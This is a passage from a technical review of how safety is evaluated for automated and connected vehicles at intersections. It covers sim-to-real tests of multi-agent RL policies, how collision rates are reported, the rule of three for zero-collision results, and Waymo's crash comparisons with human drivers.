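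Broaddus and colleagues also estimated how each group's acceleration depended on the positions of both cars over the previous three seconds, with a reaction time of half a second. In one left-turn scenario, people braked when the yielding or human-like car came close, but accelerated with the car that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to clear the way soon. If such a car hesitated halfway across, the human driver might already be accelerating.

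None of these automated cars used a policy from multi-agent reinforcement learning, and each person met only one at a time. The experiment also never had two people drive against each other, so it can't show whether people treat automated cars differently from human-driven ones. Two other simulator experiments include human-driven cars for comparison. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) pairs people with each other and with an automated car on a merging road. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* has drivers choose a gap in oncoming traffic for a left turn, with the automated cars painted yellow.

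There is some evidence that people treat automated cars differently. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) ran a supervised online experiment in which 36 drivers reported their decisions by questionnaire. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious with automated vehicles than with human-driven ones, and were more likely to behave aggressively towards the automated vehicles. Questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than observed driving, but these suggest a behaviour that is missing from both the IDM and recordings of ordinary traffic.

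This especially affects the results by CAV share. Fan's simulated drivers follow the same model whether 20 or 80 percent of the vehicles around them are CAVs. Real drivers would have time to learn how CAVs behave. If they learned that CAVs always stop for a car that pulls out, more drivers might pull out, and simulations with drivers who had never learned this could not predict the collision rate at a high CAV share.

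## Tests outside simulation and what a count of zero collisions shows

A simulator leaves out changes in how drivers behave around CAVs, as well as delays in motor response, errors in position measurements and delays in radio messages. A few groups have tested their methods on model or full-size cars, usually with no more than three real vehicles at a time.

### Model cars in the laboratory

Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, measured how collision rates change when a policy leaves its training simulator. They trained three policies with MAPPO on four simulated cars at an intersection. They then ran the policies, without further training, on a larger map that also had a loop road and ramps. The tests used three settings:

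- the training simulator, where cars carry out the policy's speed and steering commands at once,
- a "digital twin", a more detailed simulation with sensor and motor errors and a vehicle model fitted to recordings of the real model cars,
- a laboratory with model cars at 1:18 scale, each 22 cm long.

Each setting had 27 runs, in which three cars drove for 18 s.

| Setting | Collisions per 100 m | Standard deviation across runs | Distance driven outside the lane | Average speed |
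|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 0.37 | 1.33 | 46% | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 2.80 | 39% | 0.77 m/s |
| Model cars | 4.49 | 6.26 | 41% | 0.73 m/s |

At these speeds the cars covered about 1.1 km in each setting, so the rates correspond to roughly 4, 24 and 48 collisions. The model cars collided 12 times as often as the cars in the training simulator, but much of the increase had already appeared in the digital twin, which involved no real cars. In the twin and the laboratory, but not in training, a program turns the policy's commands into a short path that a separate controller follows.

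The further increase from the twin to the model cars is less certain, because it is smaller than twice its standard error even if we treat all 27 runs as independent. Beerwerth and colleagues attribute the increase to sensor noise and delays.

The researchers limited the comparison to three model cars because, when they tried five, the cars collided so often that people had to keep intervening. An overhead camera located every car, so the experiment did not test onboard sensing.

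*Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real* (Candela, Parada and colleagues, 2022) lists several causes of such losses. Real vehicles do not move exactly as the model predicts, no two behave quite alike, and, unlike simulated ones, they do not all act at the same instant. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated vehicles' steering and motors during training so that the policy does not depend on one model.

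In the experiment, three small robots drove around a track with three parked ones. The track had no intersection. Each policy had 30 runs in simulation and 30 on the track. The policy trained without randomisation earned the highest reward in simulation but the lowest of the three learned policies on the real robots. Moderate randomisation worked best there, while stronger randomisation made the robots too cautious. The best policy in a simulator may therefore not be the best one outside it. The reward combines speed, collisions, lane changes and leaving the track, so it does not give a collision rate.

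In *Mixed-Reality Digital Twins*, Samak, Samak and Krovi (2024) reduce the number of real cars a test needs by adding virtual ones. In their intersection task, four cars share their positions, headings and speeds over V2V. They report a gap between simulation and reality as low as 2.9 percent across this task and a racing task. The method makes tests cheaper, but the virtual cars still have simulated motors and sensors.

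### Full-size cars

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, used the same approach with a full-size car on a university campus in Tokyo. They had earlier tested a roadside controller for CAVs in simulation. In the new trial, one real car and one virtual car approached an intersection with a blind spot. A roadside computer with lidar took control within 25 m and sent commands to both cars over Wi-Fi.

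The cars also drove with Autoware, which received the same roadside data but planned each car's movements separately. When a pedestrian entered the blind spot, the car stopped 8.5 m away on average under roadside control and 3.2 m away under Autoware. The whole crossing took 12.1 s under roadside control and 15.2 s under Autoware. Yu and colleagues do not state the number of trials or report a collision rate. Because only one car was real, the trial could not test whether two real CAVs would avoid each other.

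The trial did measure delay. Detecting the traffic took about 29 ms, choosing an action 42 ms, sending it 8.5 ms and getting the car to respond 100 ms, for a total of about 180 ms. In separate simulations of three Japanese intersections, the group used a fixed delay of 50 ms, which covers choosing and sending the action but not the car's response.

The field test of Fang and colleagues' potential-game planner, which CoopDistill later simplified, used more real vehicles. It combined two or three real CAVs with several virtual human-driven vehicles at the Tongji Small Town test site, for a total of five to twelve vehicles. Safety drivers sat in the CAVs. The planner is not a MARL-trained policy, so the test provides little evidence about learned policies.

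Fang and colleagues describe two intersection runs in detail. In one, a commercial company's software controlled two CAVs, and an experienced human drove a third car. All three accelerated towards the intersection for 8 s, then braked abruptly and blocked one another. The human driver left first, and the safety drivers had to take over the CAVs after about 24 and 35 s.

In the other run, the potential-game planner controlled the CAVs, and all the vehicles, including three additional virtual ones, got through. But this time the human driver received speed recommendations from the planner and, after briefly considering going first, followed them. The commercial software did not have this help. The paper does not report the number of runs or an overall failure rate for the field test, so the test shows that the system can work on real cars but not how often it fails.

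### Collisions per hour, kilometre, vehicle and episode

Simulations produce many more runs, but papers report the collisions in different units. Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass through an intersection in an hour, each driving 200 m, and two of them collide. The same collision could appear in a paper as any of these figures:

| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Collisions per hour | 1 |
| Collisions per km driven | 0.0025 |
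| Share of vehicles in a collision | 0.1% |
| Share of episodes with a collision, 8 vehicles per episode | 0.4% |
| Share of episodes with a collision, 200 vehicles per episode | 10% |

HARL's results are in collisions per hour, SIGN-MAPPO's are the share of vehicles that collided, and CoopDistill's are the share of episodes with a collision. The BH-CBF results are in collisions per kilometre, but a collision between two vehicles is counted as two, which would double the second figure in the table. For their 2025 simulations, Yu and colleagues gave the share of episodes that failed, without separating collisions from other failures. For their 2026 simulations, they counted "conflicts" per CAV passage but did not define a conflict.

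The collision results for HARL and SIGN-MAPPO are not comparable, even in the same units. HARL had 11 collisions an hour among 9,600 vehicles in heavy traffic. If each collision involved two vehicles, about 0.23 percent of vehicles collided, compared with 0.10 percent for SIGN-MAPPO. That difference could come entirely from the traffic, because human drivers made up 80 percent of HARL's traffic and half of SIGN-MAPPO's, and the simulated drivers followed different rules.

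Definitions of a collision also differ. In the model-car experiment, an overlap between two cars counted as a collision only if it lasted at least three steps, or 0.3 s. This rule avoids false alarms from position errors but misses brief contact.

### What zero collisions can rule out

A test without collisions does not show that the collision rate is zero. If each trial has a probability *p* of a collision, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

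(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that after *n* trials without a collision, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the collision rate is about 3/*n*.

CoopDistill had no CAV collisions in 480 intersection episodes, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. Each CAV share was tested in only 120 episodes, so the limit for any single share is 2.5 percent. These limits apply only to episodes like those in the test, with the same simulated drivers.

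The rule also helps in judging small differences between collision rates. Fang and colleagues simulated the potential-game planner in 100 trials at each of six CAV shares. The collision rate was 1 percent with 37.5 and 50 percent CAVs, and zero at the four higher shares. Zero collisions in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 percent, so these results do not show that the planner became safer as the share rose.

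A large test with a few failures can put a tighter upper limit on the failure rate than a small test with none. The 2025 roadside controller failed in two of 10,000 episodes with three CAVs. A similar calculation puts its upper limit at about 0.06 percent, a tenth of CoopDistill's, although the episodes in the two tests are not equivalent.

For distances, the rule puts the upper limit on the collision rate at three divided by the distance driven. The CAVs with the BH-CBF filter had no collisions when they replaced recorded drivers over 115 km, so the limit is one collision per 38 km. If each of the ten trained policies drove the full set of recordings, the total would be 1,150 km and the limit would be one collision per 383 km. But these runs would repeat the same traffic with the same filter, so they would provide less evidence than 1,150 km of different traffic.

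Human drivers crash far less often than either limit. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an official rate of about 4.4 crashes per million vehicle miles for U.S. passenger cars in 2018, or one per 366,000 km. A driver at this rate would almost certainly complete 115 km without a crash, and a driver who crashed 100 times as often would still have a 97 percent chance of doing so. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system crashes less often than the official rate would require about 1.1 million km of driving without a crash, nearly 10,000 times the distance in the test.

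This comparison is rough because official figures omit many minor crashes and cover all kinds of road. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a U.S. research organisation funded by insurers, estimates that around half of all crashes go unreported. Doubling the human crash rate to account for these would reduce the required distance to about 550,000 km. Roundabouts also involve more conflicts per kilometre than the average road, which would reduce the distance further, but not to anywhere near 115 km.

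Severe crashes are rarer, so ruling them out takes even more driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles with trained operators as enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often minor collisions happen, but not severe ones.

### How a proof differs from a count

If the assumptions behind the BH-CBF filter hold, the vehicles do not collide in any situation the proof covers, including untested ones. This guarantee does not depend on the number of trials, so the rule of three does not limit it. The rule applies to how often a system fails when the assumptions may not hold.

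If an assumption of a safety proof fails, the proof gives no collision rate. The BH-CBF proof, for example, assumes no delay, but the Tokyo trial measured about 180 ms from detection to response. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 m, which is 25 times the filter's 10 cm clearance.

Counting collisions requires no such model. The count includes failures nobody anticipated if they occur during the test, but it covers only the conditions tested. Outside the simulator, it also tests the proof's assumptions.

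Fang and colleagues prove that their potential game has an equilibrium, but this does not rule out collisions with drivers who don't follow that equilibrium, and some of their simulations included collisions.

### Driverless taxis at intersections

Driverless taxis have driven far enough to be compared with human drivers. The largest published dataset comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares their crashes with police records from the same cities, adjusted for where in each city the taxis drive. For injury crashes, it also adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the police count.

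In *Rise of the machines*, an independent comparison for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash descriptions that companies must file and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Comparison | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
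|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 0.06 | 1.49 | −96% |
| Waymo: intersection crashes between vehicles with an airbag deployment | 0.04 | 0.89 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues: T-bone and angle crashes | 0.46 | 1.18 | −61% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the last row is a 41 to 74 percent reduction. T-bone and angle crashes are typical of intersections but can also happen elsewhere.

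Waymo's human benchmark rate for injury crashes alone is higher than IIHS's human benchmark rate for all police-reported T-bone and angle crashes, most likely because of Waymo's two adjustments and the different mix of cities and years. The size of the reduction therefore depends partly on the benchmark. Empty taxis also lower the number of injuries, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. But even if Waymo's cars had been in 30 injury crashes at intersections instead of 15, the reduction from its benchmark of 404 would still have been 93 percent.

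Other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in driverless crashes, across all operators, with the mix in human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large among driverless crashes as among human crashes. A language model classified the crashes from the operators' descriptions, and a check that used only the coded movements did not confirm the difference under every weighting of the human data. The comparison also cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

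One of Jang's findings fits the concern that a CAV can still be hit after stopping in an intersection. In crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, the automated car was stationary at impact 20 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven cars in the same position. Only some of the 576 driverless crashes were of this type, so the 20 percent figure is imprecise.

The taxi data show that automated cars can cross intersections among human drivers with far fewer injury crashes than those drivers have. The data do not test learned policies for agreeing on a crossing order by radio, and the taxis follow ordinary traffic lights and signs. The data also come from traffic with very few automated cars. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars drove about one mile for every 4,400 driven by people, or roughly 0.02 percent, whereas the simulations of mixed traffic usually start at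 20 percent automated cars.

At such a low share, two automated cars rarely meet at an intersection, so the data contain little evidence about how they would interact. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes in April and May 2023, each between two cars operated by Cruise.
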